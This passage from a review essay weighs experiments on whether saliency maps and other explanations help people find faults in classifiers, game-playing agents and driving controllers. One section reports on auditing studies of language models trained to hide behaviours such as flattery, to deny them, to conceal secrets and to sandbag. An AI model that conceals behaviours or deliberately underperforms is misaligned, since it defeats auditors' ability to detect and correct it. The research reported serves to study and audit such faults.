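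The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. More than 80 percent had experience with machine learning. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the network's breed predictions, and maps made by one of three methods. They rated whether the network was ready for sale on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

Testers firmly rejected a network trained on random labels, one with a randomised final layer, and one shown breeds it had never learned. They did so mainly because the breed names were wrong, which they could see without a map. A network that had learned each breed with its own background, such as snow for Great Pyrenees, was a harder case because it can name the breeds correctly for the wrong reason. The table shows the average ratings.

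| Map | Sound network | Network trained on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models from the maps. That seems too harsh on two of the methods. Testers rated the faulty network at least 1.5 points lower than the sound one when they saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps, but slightly higher when they saw Integrated Gradients maps. Some testers recommended the faulty network even though most said its maps did not highlight what they expected. Nobody judged the networks without maps, so the lower ratings may partly reflect suspicion of the photographs, which included pugs on a highway.

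### Predicting a network's mistakes

People who understand a network should be able to predict when it will fail. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested this with natural errors instead of planted ones. In the study, 64 people with technical backgrounds predicted whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 new photographs. For each prediction, they saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results, and half of the participants also saw saliency maps for those 12. All participants earned a bonus for each correct prediction.

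Participants with maps predicted 60.7 percent of the results correctly, compared with 55.1 percent for those without. The difference was barely statistically significant and amounts to less than one extra photograph out of 14. Confidence was about the same in both groups. Both groups did worse than a person who answered "yes" every time, who would have scored 71 percent because the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs.

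The maps changed which image features participants thought the network used. With maps, 83.9 percent of the features they mentioned were things a map can highlight, such as legs or an outline, compared with 54.6 percent without maps. People with maps mentioned colour and background less often. This shift could mislead them if poor contrast or lighting caused an error, because neither has a single location for a map to mark.

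Participants expected the network to be right 67.3 percent of the time, but the researchers had chosen photographs on which it was right only 42.9 percent of the time. Across both groups, people correctly predicted 46.9 percent of the false detections and 36.7 percent of the missed animals. The paper's conclusion gives higher figures, 49.2 and 43.8 percent, which appear to be for people with maps. If so, the overall averages imply that people correctly predicted about 46 percent of errors with maps and 37 percent without, and that the maps made almost no difference when the network was right. That would be a small but real benefit, but the result is based on only eight photographs, and Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design does not support conclusions about separate kinds of outcome.

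They also found that maps of missed animals were of little use, because they usually highlighted very little.

### Data scientists who explained the faults away

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had planted six common problems of the kind that data scientists have to find as part of their job. Six participants used charts from a model designed to be readable, and five used SHAP charts of a more complex one.

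| Problem | How it appeared | Found by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | A tenth of the high earners had their age replaced by 38 | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employees appeared under three names | 1 |
| Redundant features | Education appeared twice, in different forms | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Working hours fell into very broad groups | 3 |
| Old data | The model had learned from 1994 incomes | 10 |
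| Too little evidence | Participants had to suggest improvements from 20 errors | 8 |

A person can doubt that a model from 1994 would work today without looking at a chart. For the four problems planted in the data itself, the data scientists made 11 of 44 possible detections, or 25 percent, even though they were asked directly about each affected feature and any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as a detection.

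Participants nevertheless rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The false ages produced an obvious spike at 38, but one participant decided that it made sense, remarking, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it." Another ran extra tests on age, found that they agreed with the chart, and concluded that nothing was wrong. Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular. Because no group worked without charts, the experiment can't show whether the charts caused people to miss faults, but it does show that specialists can see a sign of a fault and invent a reason for it.

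Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people who had experience with machine learning. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names in the charts so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable but no less willing to deploy it, and few mentioned any suspicion. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model favourably for deployment.

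Experience seemed to help, since people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. But experience had only modest negative correlations with confidence in the explanations (−0.17) and in the model (−0.27). Everyone in the survey judged a model trained on the faulty data, so experienced participants may have been more suspicious of models in general rather than better at recognising a bad one.

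### An accurate explanation that hides a fault

Even specialists can't find a fault from an explanation that leaves it out. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed that an explanation can match a model's decisions perfectly and still hide what they depend on. In their simplest example, two inputs, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value. The model answers "yes" when x₂ is at least 0, but according to the explanation it does so when x₁ is at least 0. The two agree in every case, although the model never uses x₁. Pedestrians and crossing stripes appear together often enough to cause a similar confusion, even though they don't always coincide.

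The researchers asked 47 law students which information a model should use to recommend whether to release defendants on bail. The students thought it most important to include earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court, and most important to leave out race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored earlier jail time and failures to appear.

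In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either the model's actual rules or one of three simplified sets of rules that imitated its decisions. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| Rules shown | Agreement with the model | Students who would trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Race, gender and the wanted records | 98.9% | 10% |
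| None of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Only the wanted records | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, but the gap between 9.1 and 88 percent is too large to dismiss as chance. The students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. They applied their legal knowledge sensibly, rejecting the model when they saw race and gender in the rules and usually accepting it when they didn't. The explanations misled them by leaving out the evidence they were looking for.

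Six other students could explore different explanations, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that reviewers should be able to choose what to examine. The explanations were written rules, which may persuade people more than heat maps. Still, a developer who shows an assessor only the sensible-looking maps could hide a controller's faults in much the same way, even without intending to.

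### Suspected and unsuspected faults

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, separately tested cases where a fault is suspected in advance and cases where it is not. An engineer who suspects that a controller responds to a particular road sign can make maps of scenes with that sign, but without that suspicion, the engineer has to recognise the problem among thousands of ordinary maps.

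In one task, a network estimated children's stage of development from hand X-rays. The researchers added a hospital tag to every training image from children who had not reached puberty. In other versions, they added stripes or blurred the background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images changed its answer to the linked category more than 85 percent of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10 percent of the time for every cue and category.

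When the tag was in the image, the faulty network's maps resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with similarities between 0.65 and 0.81 (1 means identical). The sound network's maps for tagged images also resembled the ideal map, with similarities between 0.46 and 0.61, although that network didn't rely on the tag. A bright tag is therefore a reason to test the network with and without the tag, not proof of a fault. For the blurred background, the similarity between the faulty network's maps and the ideal map was at most 0.21, so the maps largely failed to reveal the fault even to someone who knew what to look for.

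A map can't highlight the tag if the image doesn't contain it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives a newer example, in which a network mistook a sheep for a cow because of a red patch in its training images. The sheep photograph had no patch, so its GradCAM map could not reveal the cause. The researchers found the cause by tracing the network's answer back to influential training images and mapping those. Similarly, if a controller brakes wrongly only near a certain billboard, maps from drives that never pass the billboard can't reveal the fault.

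In the 2022 study, 200 people, including 51 machine learning researchers or practitioners, then rated dog classifiers for deployment, again from 1 to 5. Only some participants received a warning about possible false cues. Some saw only the network's predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad maps, the most influential training images, or TCAV scores, which measure how strongly an answer depends on a concept the user has chosen, such as stripes. The table gives the median ratings.

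| Shown | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for people without a warning. The median ratings are slightly more favorable to saliency maps. People with maps rated the faulty network at 3, one point below the sound one, while people with only predictions rated both at 4. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, the maps made people hesitate but did not lead them to reject the network. The warning did not lower that rating further.

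In the tests of the maps themselves, saliency maps helped confirm a suspected fault if it was visible and present in the image. Even then, people who had the maps did not reliably act on them. The evidence that maps help people discover an unsuspected fault is much weaker. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues, and it proposes a way to score different kinds of explanation for this purpose. However, a measurable difference between the explanations of a faulty model and a sound one helps reviewers only if they can recognise it as a sign of a fault.

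Some newer studies with people do not test whether participants discover faults unprompted. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), the instructions told participants that the models relied on false cues, gave the example of a network that identified wolves by the snow behind them, and asked participants to mark suspicious concepts. This is a useful test of whether people can help repair a model with a known type of fault. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated 60 pairs of images and maps on whether each map gave enough information and whether it made them trust the network's answer. Those ratings can't show whether the students would have noticed a faulty network.

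### Blind audits of language models

Researchers have developed the planted-fault design furthest for language models. In an auditing game, they train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and an auditor who doesn't know what it is tries to identify it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) explains that researchers usually measure an interpretability tool by how much better the auditor does with it than without it. The dog and income experiments lacked this comparison.

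Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues made 56 such models for *AuditBench* (2026), each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

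The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which did not examine the audited model's internals, raised this to 58.0 percent. It used a second language model to write many varied texts, had the audited model continue them, and gave the agent the results.

Tools that examined or altered the model's internal activity did less well. On models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models that had learned from example conversations, they made almost no difference. One tool, meant to push the model's internal activity towards honesty, lowered the agent's overall success rate to 22.3 percent.

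Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. The agent sometimes hardly used the tool, sometimes could not separate the evidence from noise, and sometimes failed to form the right hypothesis from it. The data scientists who saw the spike at age 38 had a similar problem. But every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

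Human audits are harder to repeat because a team that knows the answer is no longer blind. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team examined ten models for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. This sample is too small to estimate a detection rate. Several techniques looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. They acknowledge that these results are not strong evidence that the techniques would have worked in a blind audit.

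In other tests, auditors have only a partial idea of what fault to look for. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), an AI auditor tries to guess a secret that a model conceals, such as the user's gender, after receiving some information about it. The method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) requires less prior knowledge. It retrains a small part of the model on a fixed set of examples, which can bring out a hidden behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. The method has worked in controlled settings, but the researchers have not yet compared it with other auditing methods.

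These audits show that an auditor can sometimes find a fault without knowing what it is beforehand, and that looking inside the model sometimes helps. They are weak evidence about heat maps of controllers. A language model answers in words, an auditor can question it thousands of times, and a short phrase can describe the hidden behaviour. A controller's fault might be that it brakes half a second late in low sun, which nobody can discover by asking it. Most of the audited faults also came from narrow extra training, and *Would this change your answer?* notes that a tool's benefit may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

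The success of varied prompts in *AuditBench* probably has a closer parallel in driving. An engineer can run a controller through many different simulated scenes, watch what it does, and use the maps to help choose the next ones.

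## Experiments in which people watch reinforcement learning agents

A controller acts many times a second, and each action changes the situation it faces next, so anyone reviewing it has to judge its behaviour from a sample of moments. Several research teams have tested whether maps help with this, nearly always using agents that play simple games. Games are useful here because researchers can train good and bad agents, measure exactly how well each one plays, and show them to people who need no special knowledge.

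### An agent that copied its moves from the screen

The most favourable result for saliency maps comes from Greydanus and colleagues, who also developed the blur method. They planted a fault in agents for three Atari games. At the top of each frame, they added a row of "hint pixels" encoding the move that a strong "expert" agent was most likely to make. An agent learning to copy the expert could succeed by reading the hints and ignoring the game. Control agents had the same training, but their hint pixels held random values, so they had to use the game. All the agents learned to play at least as well as people, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them.

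Thirty-one students watched videos of one faulty and one sound agent playing Breakout and were asked which had the more robust strategy. They then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again.

| Agent chosen as more robust | Plain video | Video with saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Sound agent | 11 (35.5%) | 18 (58.1%) |
| Faulty agent | 15 (48.4%) | 8 (25.8%) |
| Can't tell | 5 (16.1%) | 5 (16.1%) |

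A change in criterion can't easily explain this improvement, because trusting every agent more would have given the students no reason to prefer the sound one. The students' comments also suggest that the maps caused the improvement. Those who switched to the sound agent generally said they had seen that the other one responded mainly to "the green dots".

The experiment has weaknesses, though. Every student saw the plain videos first, so by the second answer they had spent longer watching both agents. Being asked the same question again right after seeing something new may also have encouraged them to change their answers. Showing half the students the maps first would have controlled for the order. Greydanus and colleagues give no significance test, and the strength of the evidence is unclear because the published percentages don't show how many students switched in each direction. If seven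 switched to the sound agent and none switched away, chance would produce a change this one-sided about 1.6 percent of the time. If ten switched to it and three away, the figure would be about 9 percent. Including a pair of equally sound agents would have tested whether maps also lead people to see differences that don't exist.

A map was also ideal for revealing this fault. The hints sat in a strip where nothing in the game happens, so any brightness there looked out of place. Each hint gave the answer for only the current frame, so the agent could not rely on its memory of earlier frames, and blurring the hint was very likely to change its output. A driving controller would have a comparable fault if it had learned to read its steering from a caption in the corner of its training videos, but not if it braked half a second late for pedestrians, because no part of the picture corresponds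 to the delay.

Even with this fault, at least three students recognised what the faulty agent was using but did not choose the sound agent as more robust. With the maps, 21 of the 31 students said that the faulty agent relied mainly on the hint pixels, but only 18 chose the sound agent.

Greydanus and colleagues also used saliency maps to investigate agents that played badly. The map for a Ms. Pac-Man agent showed little saliency on the ghosts the agent was supposed to avoid, so the researchers checked the reward and found that the agent lost no points when a ghost caught it. The agent's poor scores had already shown that something was wrong, but the map led the researchers to a useful hypothesis.

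### Describing an agent and predicting its moves

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger experiment with 124 people, mostly students, none of whom had studied AI. The participants watched an agent control a tank in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent chose an object to attack, gaining points for damage to enemies and losing points for damage to its own side. One group saw only the game, and the other groups also saw saliency maps, "reward bars" or both.

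The reward bars split the agent's forecast of its future score into six parts:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is a possible action, and each part covers one kind of reward, such as damage to enemy forts. The agent takes the action with the highest total. Suppose it predicts that one attack will earn 90 points for destroying an enemy fort but lose 30 for damage to friendly forts, and that another will earn 50 points with no loss. The agent chooses the first attack because its total is 60 points rather than 50, and the bars show the gains and losses that make up each total.

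To make the saliency maps, the researchers changed one property of one object, for example by turning an enemy into a friend, and measured how much the forecast changed. They told participants that the maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". This comparison is easy to grasp, but the agent has no gaze, and the maps measured how sensitive a forecast was to changes in the objects.

At the end, participants described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored their descriptions. People who saw both the saliency maps and the bars scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). People who saw the bars, with or without the maps, also scored significantly higher than people who did not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for the maps gave a smaller difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.086), and people who saw only the maps did not score significantly higher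 than people who saw no explanation.

The participants also predicted each of the agent's targets before they saw its choice and the explanation for it, so an explanation could help only with later decisions. No group clearly improved during the session. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations made the worst predictions and people with no explanation made the best. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the tank would attack the weakest enemy. Another, who had seen both the maps and the bars, tried to combine several factors and predicted the wrong target.

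Anderson and colleagues attribute this to information overload, which is plausible because people with both explanations had limited time to take in the bars and four rows of maps. But the researchers picked these three decisions after seeing the results, and each of the four groups did best on some of the other decisions. The evidence that the explanations made predictions worse is therefore weak.

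The agent also had an unintended flaw. It predicted heavy losses from damage to its own side even when attacking an enemy. During training, it had sometimes acted at random and hit friendly units, and its predictions still allowed for such accidents after the random actions had stopped. Only eight of the 124 participants showed that they understood this. All eight had seen the reward bars, so none were among those who saw only saliency maps.

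The bars could reveal this flaw because they showed the size of the expected losses, while the maps showed only which objects affected the forecast. Even so, roughly seven in eight people who saw the bars did not mention the flaw.

In Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, 40 people predicted the moves of a Ms. Pac-Man agent. The maps in this experiment distinguished objects that made an action more attractive from those that made it less so, which the blur scores cannot do. The researchers painted over one object at a time and calculated

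w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

If removing a pellet from the picture lowers the agent's value for moving right from 12 to 9, the pellet scores +3. If removing a ghost raises that value from 12 to 20, the ghost scores −8.

Participants watched ten clips that each stopped just before an important move. After each one, they saw either three screenshots from the end of the clip or saliency maps of those frames, and predicted which way the agent would go. They were right 58.0 percent of the time with maps and 56.5 percent with screenshots. The difference was not significant and amounts to about one extra correct prediction for every seven people.

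The averages hide large differences between clips. In one, the agent could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Seventy-five percent of the people with screenshots expected it to go for the cherry, as a human player might, while 60 percent of those with maps correctly expected it to keep going down. In another clip, the people with screenshots did significantly better. The maps replaced the screenshots, so people with maps couldn't see the walls or tell clearly what each object was. They might have done better with both.

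Many participants may have found the maps hard to read. In a separate task, they watched a clip and judged whether a set of maps came from it. They were right 61.0 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5 percent in the first half of the task to 65.5 percent in the second, so practice might help.

None of this measures fault detection directly. To recognise a fault, a person also has to know what the agent should have done. Someone who correctly predicts that a car will not slow down for a cyclist might wrongly assume that it doesn't need to.

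### The choice of clips

Reviewers can't watch everything a controller does, so they can instead be shown a policy summary, a short set of clips chosen to show how an agent behaves in important situations. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) tested policy summaries and saliency maps in the same experiment, with 133 people recruited online.

The researchers trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One earned points for everything that counts in the game, one earned points only for power pills, and one had an extra penalty for getting caught by a ghost. A program then ranked the situations in each agent's recorded play by importance:

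I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a)

A situation's importance is the difference in value between the best action and the next best. If they are worth 10 and 3, the importance is 7, but if they are worth 10 and 9.8, it is only 0.2 because the choice hardly matters. The program selected five important situations for each agent, avoided near-duplicates, and included the ten steps before and after each. Other participants saw clips of five randomly selected situations. About half the people in each group also saw saliency maps, shown as green highlights on the video.

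In one of the two main tasks, participants saw the agents in pairs and chose which should play on their behalf, earning a small bonus if they picked the one that scored more points. In the other, they selected the objects that mattered most to each agent, gaining points for correct selections and losing points for incorrect ones.

| Shown | Better agent chosen | Average score for selecting objects |
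|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random clips with maps | 65% | 0.73 |
| Important clips | 70% | 2.50 |
| Important clips with maps | 71% | 2.55 |

People who saw random clips without saliency maps were barely better than chance at choosing the better agent. Showing important clips instead raised accuracy significantly, to 70 percent, and also clearly improved the selection of objects. Saliency maps brought no significant benefit in either task, and they made almost no difference when added to important clips.

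With random clips, the maps raised the share of correct choices between agents by 11 percentage points (p = 0.062) but halved the score for selecting objects. Huber and colleagues tested only whether the maps improved that score. A test of whether they lowered it would have given a p-value of about 0.035, and a test for an effect in either direction about 0.07. The maps may have misled some people about what the agents were doing, but with so many comparisons, one result of this size could also be due to chance.

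People's written descriptions of the agents' strategies were somewhat better when they saw saliency maps with the important clips, but the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.088). The difference arose mainly because more people mentioned that the agents responded to the area around Pac-Man. Saliency maps show this kind of information, which is not obvious from watching the game.

Most participants seem to have paid little attention to the maps. In the object-selection task, fewer than a third of the reasons they gave referred to the green highlights, and in the choice between agents even fewer did. Some people in the pilot studies also misread the maps. An agent that had not yet learned which information mattered produced highlights scattered over the maze, and these people thought it was good because it was considering more information. This is a clear example of how a map can create unwarranted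 trust, although Huber and colleagues do not report how many people made the mistake.

People who know more about AI may read the maps better. Among participants who had taken an AI course or done AI research, those who saw maps averaged 2.25 to 2.5 correct choices out of three, compared with 1.6 for those who saw important clips without maps. But these groups had only four or five people each, so the difference is little more than a reason to run an experiment with specialists.

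The evidence for carefully chosen clips is stronger. Huber and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments, with 40 and 48 people, in which clips of important situations helped participants identify the better of two Pac-Man agents. The agents differed in how long they had trained.

However, importance depends on the agent's own forecasts, which is a weakness for safety. If a driving controller has not learned that a pedestrian at the kerb matters, it may give braking and not braking similar values, and the summary will leave out the clips a reviewer most needs to see. The formula can also miss real emergencies. If braking at full force and at 95 percent would both prevent a collision, their values may be almost equal, so the calculated importance will be close to zero.

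### More trust without better predictions

Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that played Amidar, the maze game in which Atrey and colleagues tested claims based on saliency maps. People had good reason to distrust the agent, because it played significantly worse on average when the researchers removed one enemy, which should have made the game easier. Yet its normal play looked sophisticated because it seemed to hide until enemies had passed, and the researchers worried that viewers would credit it with tactics it had not learned.

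Their explanations used a graph, a written commentary and coloured borders rather than saliency maps. The graph showed how wrong the agent's score forecasts were and how far the current situation was from anything in its training, and the commentary interpreted the graph. The borders showed whether the agent would still earn at least 75 percent of its usual score after small changes to the game, such as moving the player. These are facts about performance, so they could in principle have helped people judge when to trust the agent.

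The experiment had 18 participants, who watched three versions of the agent either with or without the explanations. On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged 3.32 with explanations and 2.60 without. The abstract calls this increase statistically significant, but the results section reports it as not significant (p = 0.058). That p-value appears to come from a test for an increase only. A test for a difference in either direction would give about 0.12.

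The rise in acceptance from 2.67 to 4.02 was significant. But all four questions about acceptance, and two of the eight about trust, concerned the interface, for example whether it was easy to use. A person could rate the interface highly because it had exposed the agent's weaknesses. The explanation group also had about 15 minutes of training, compared with less than five for the others, which may have affected the ratings.

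The participants then looked at 36 still frames and predicted how well each version of the agent would perform. The explanations improved their predictions only slightly, and Druce and colleagues acknowledge that people may not have understood the agent much better. The experiment therefore gives weak evidence that the explanations increased trust and no good evidence that they improved understanding.

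The agent played well in the ordinary game, and a trust rating of 3.32 is only slightly above the middle of the scale, so the experiment doesn't establish that the extra trust was unwarranted. A better test would have checked whether people who saw explanations trusted the agent less in a game with a missing enemy.

### When people would take over from a driving controller

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, asked people whether they would take control from a controller, which is closer to a real safety decision than a trust rating. They call a situation a critical state if the best action is much better than the average one:

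max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

The threshold t sets how large the difference must be. Unlike Huber and colleagues' formula, this one can detect an emergency with two good solutions. If two of ten actions are worth 10 and the rest are worth 0, the best action is no better than the second best, but it is 8 points better than the average.

In a first experiment, 72 people judged controllers for Pong. Most of them saw a set of supposedly critical states, which the researchers had assembled with at most one error. When the controller took the wrong action in one of these states, people trusted it much less and were more willing to take over. When the set left out a type of situation that was critical, or included one that was not, trust did not fall significantly. If a controller has not learned that a situation is dangerous, that situation will be missing from its critical states.

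The second experiment used two controllers that steered a simulated car past slower traffic on a highway. One had trained for 10,000 rounds and crashed about once in 700 time steps, and the other had trained for 3,000 rounds and crashed about once in 640. The crash rates were similar partly because some crashes were unavoidable, but the less-trained controller also failed in a few simple situations that the other handled.

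Sixty people judged both controllers. They saw ten critical states, a minute of ordinary driving, or a set of random situations, then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine new situations, seven of them critical.

People who had seen critical states were significantly more willing to take over from the worse controller than from the better one (p = 0.001), while the other two groups did not distinguish significantly between them. Answers to the trust questionnaire also tended to favour the better controller after people had seen its critical states, but not significantly, so an experiment that measured only trust would have missed the clearest benefit.

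People who had seen critical states were also less likely to take over from either controller, which Huang and colleagues present as an advantage. The clips seem to have made people better at telling the controllers apart but also more trusting overall, as in the earlier example where maps raised both sensitivity and the criterion. More trust is helpful where the controller can cope, but where the worse controller fails, a supervisor who has seen its critical states might intervene less often than one who has watched a minute of ordinary driving. The combined result for the seven situations does not show whether this happened.

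The participants also looked at still pictures and had no car to control. A real driver would have to recognise the situation and act in time.

### Judging changes and explaining failures

Developers often need to know whether a new version of a controller is better than the old one. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants corrected an agent's moves in a small grid world, where it collected coloured balls and tried to avoid lava. A program then proposed a new version of the agent that matched the corrections more closely, and participants decided whether to accept it. They repeated this process for five rounds. The researchers warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

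The analysis covered 280 people in four groups. One group received each update automatically without a demonstration. The other three groups saw the old and new agents side by side, either on the board where they had made their corrections, on a random board, or on a board where the two agents' scores differed most.

People who saw contrasting boards correctly judged 72.7 percent of the updates that made the agent worse overall, compared with 42.0 percent for people who saw the original board again. The second group therefore accepted more than half of these harmful updates. People who saw contrasting boards were also slightly better at recognising helpful updates, so they had not simply become more suspicious of change.

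The original board was better for judging whether an update had helped on that board. When the update had helped there, 89.8 percent of people who saw the original board judged correctly, compared with 77.7 percent of those who saw a contrasting board. An engineer who tests a repaired controller only in the scene that prompted the repair could make the same mistake as these participants, seeing a real improvement there and missing damage elsewhere.

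The three groups that saw demonstrations did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with them. People who saw the original board even rated their demonstrations highest for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. As in the X-ray experiment, people's opinions of an explanation did not reliably indicate its value.

The method requires a reliable score, because the program uses one to find the board where the agents differ most. If the score captured everything that mattered, a computer could compare the agents without human help. Contrasting clips should be most useful when the score is incomplete and people can recognise something it leaves out, such as a car cutting in front of others to make good progress. Solomon and colleagues did not test that case.

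In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025), people knew that an agent had failed and had to find out why. The agent was a simulated robot that had learned to make coffee in a fixed environment. The researchers then moved, blocked or removed an object so that the robot failed.

All 70 participants saw a video of each failure and four snapshots from it. With each snapshot, 37 of them also saw a generated picture of how the world would have had to look for the robot to choose the right action. The researchers produced these pictures with a reverse world model, a network trained to reconstruct an earlier situation from a later one and the action that led to it. If the researchers had moved a stove and the robot acted as if it were still in its old place, a participant could notice the change by comparing the snapshot with the generated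 picture.

Participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess would be right one time in 16. They identified the cause in 64.9 percent of cases with the generated pictures and 26.5 percent without them. When an essential object was missing, they were right in four out of five cases with the pictures. When the missing object was not essential, they were right in only 27.0 percent of cases with the pictures and 3.0 percent without.

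This is a large benefit, probably because the pictures, like the highlighted routes in the maze experiments, gave people something concrete to compare. But the experiment tested whether people could diagnose failures, not whether they could detect them, and it included no successful runs that people could have mistaken for failures.

The participants given generated pictures also reported more trust (p = 0.034), although every run they had seen was a failure. If they were rating the error reports, which had helped them, the increase makes sense. Singh and colleagues interpret it as trust in the agent, which would be harder to justify, because knowing that a robot fails whenever someone moves the stove is useful but is not a reason to expect the robot to perform well.

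*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) focuses on safety. The method summarises an agent's behaviour as a graph in which each point represents a group of similar situations and each arrow represents an action. Each point also shows forecasts of the reward the agent will earn and the risk that it will break a safety rule.

In one user study, Shefin and colleagues compared nine combinations of explanations and safety measures, using both vulnerable and safer agents under deliberate attack. People understood the agents about equally accurately with the new graphs, which include risk forecasts, and with an older kind that doesn't. Both kinds of graph worked better than explanations of single decisions, so seeing an agent's overall behaviour seems to have helped. Another study asked people to identify the safer of two agents, and they report that the graphs were useful for this. However, the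 forecasts can be inaccurate, with errors in the estimated risk of up to about a third.

### What the experiments measured

None of the experiments with saliency maps asked people to accept or reject agents one at a time when some were sound and others faulty, so they can't show how often maps lead reviewers to approve a faulty controller or reject a sound one. Choosing between two agents tests whether people can tell them apart, but an assessor often has to judge a single controller without a sound one to compare it to.

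| Study | What people did | Agents | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greydanus and colleagues | Chose the more robust agent | One sound, one with a planted fault | 58.1% correct with maps, 35.5% before |
| Anderson and colleagues | Described an agent and predicted its moves | One agent with an unplanned flaw | No significant benefit from maps alone |
| Iyer and colleagues | Predicted moves | One agent | 58.0% correct with maps, 56.5% with screenshots |
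| Huber and colleagues | Chose the better agent and described strategies | Three agents with different rewards | Important clips helped; maps had no significant effect |
| Druce and colleagues | Rated trust and predicted performance | Three versions of a brittle agent | More trust (p = 0.058), little change in prediction; no maps |
| Huang and colleagues | Said whether they would take over | A better and a worse driving controller | Critical states helped people distinguish them but reduced takeovers from both |
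| Solomon and colleagues | Accepted or rejected updates | Updates that helped or harmed | 72.7% of harmful updates judged correctly with contrasting clips, 42.0% with the original board |
| Singh and colleagues | Identified the cause of a known failure | Agents that always failed | 64.9% correct with generated pictures, 26.5% without |
| Shefin and colleagues | Answered questions about agents and chose the safer one | Vulnerable and safer agents | Graphs of overall behaviour worked better than explanations of single decisions |

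## Studies of drivers and passengers shown what an automated vehicle perceives

A passenger in an automated car is more likely to see a picture of the surrounding traffic than a saliency map. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) describes such pictures from the robotaxi company Waymo. One draws boxes around nearby road users, another shows where each might go and how likely that is, and a third shows the path the car has chosen. The pictures are useful to engineers and testers, and the paper suggests that showing them to the car's passengers could also "instil confidence in its behavior over time".

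Most experiments with drivers and passengers use displays of detected objects or planned paths, or short written and spoken messages, so their results apply to saliency maps only indirectly. A box around a pedestrian means that the perception software has detected the pedestrian, but it doesn't show that the detection affected the braking. A saliency map is supposed to show such an effect, and Kim and Canny tested for one by blacking out parts of their attention maps. Passengers can also check a box by looking out of the window, which they can't do for a bright patch on a saliency map.

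These experiments measure up to three things: trust, situation awareness, and whether and how soon a person takes over the driving. Trust is usually measured with a questionnaire. Situation awareness is how well a person knows what is around the car and what is likely to happen next. A display can improve one of the three without improving the others.

### Wrong explanations of good driving

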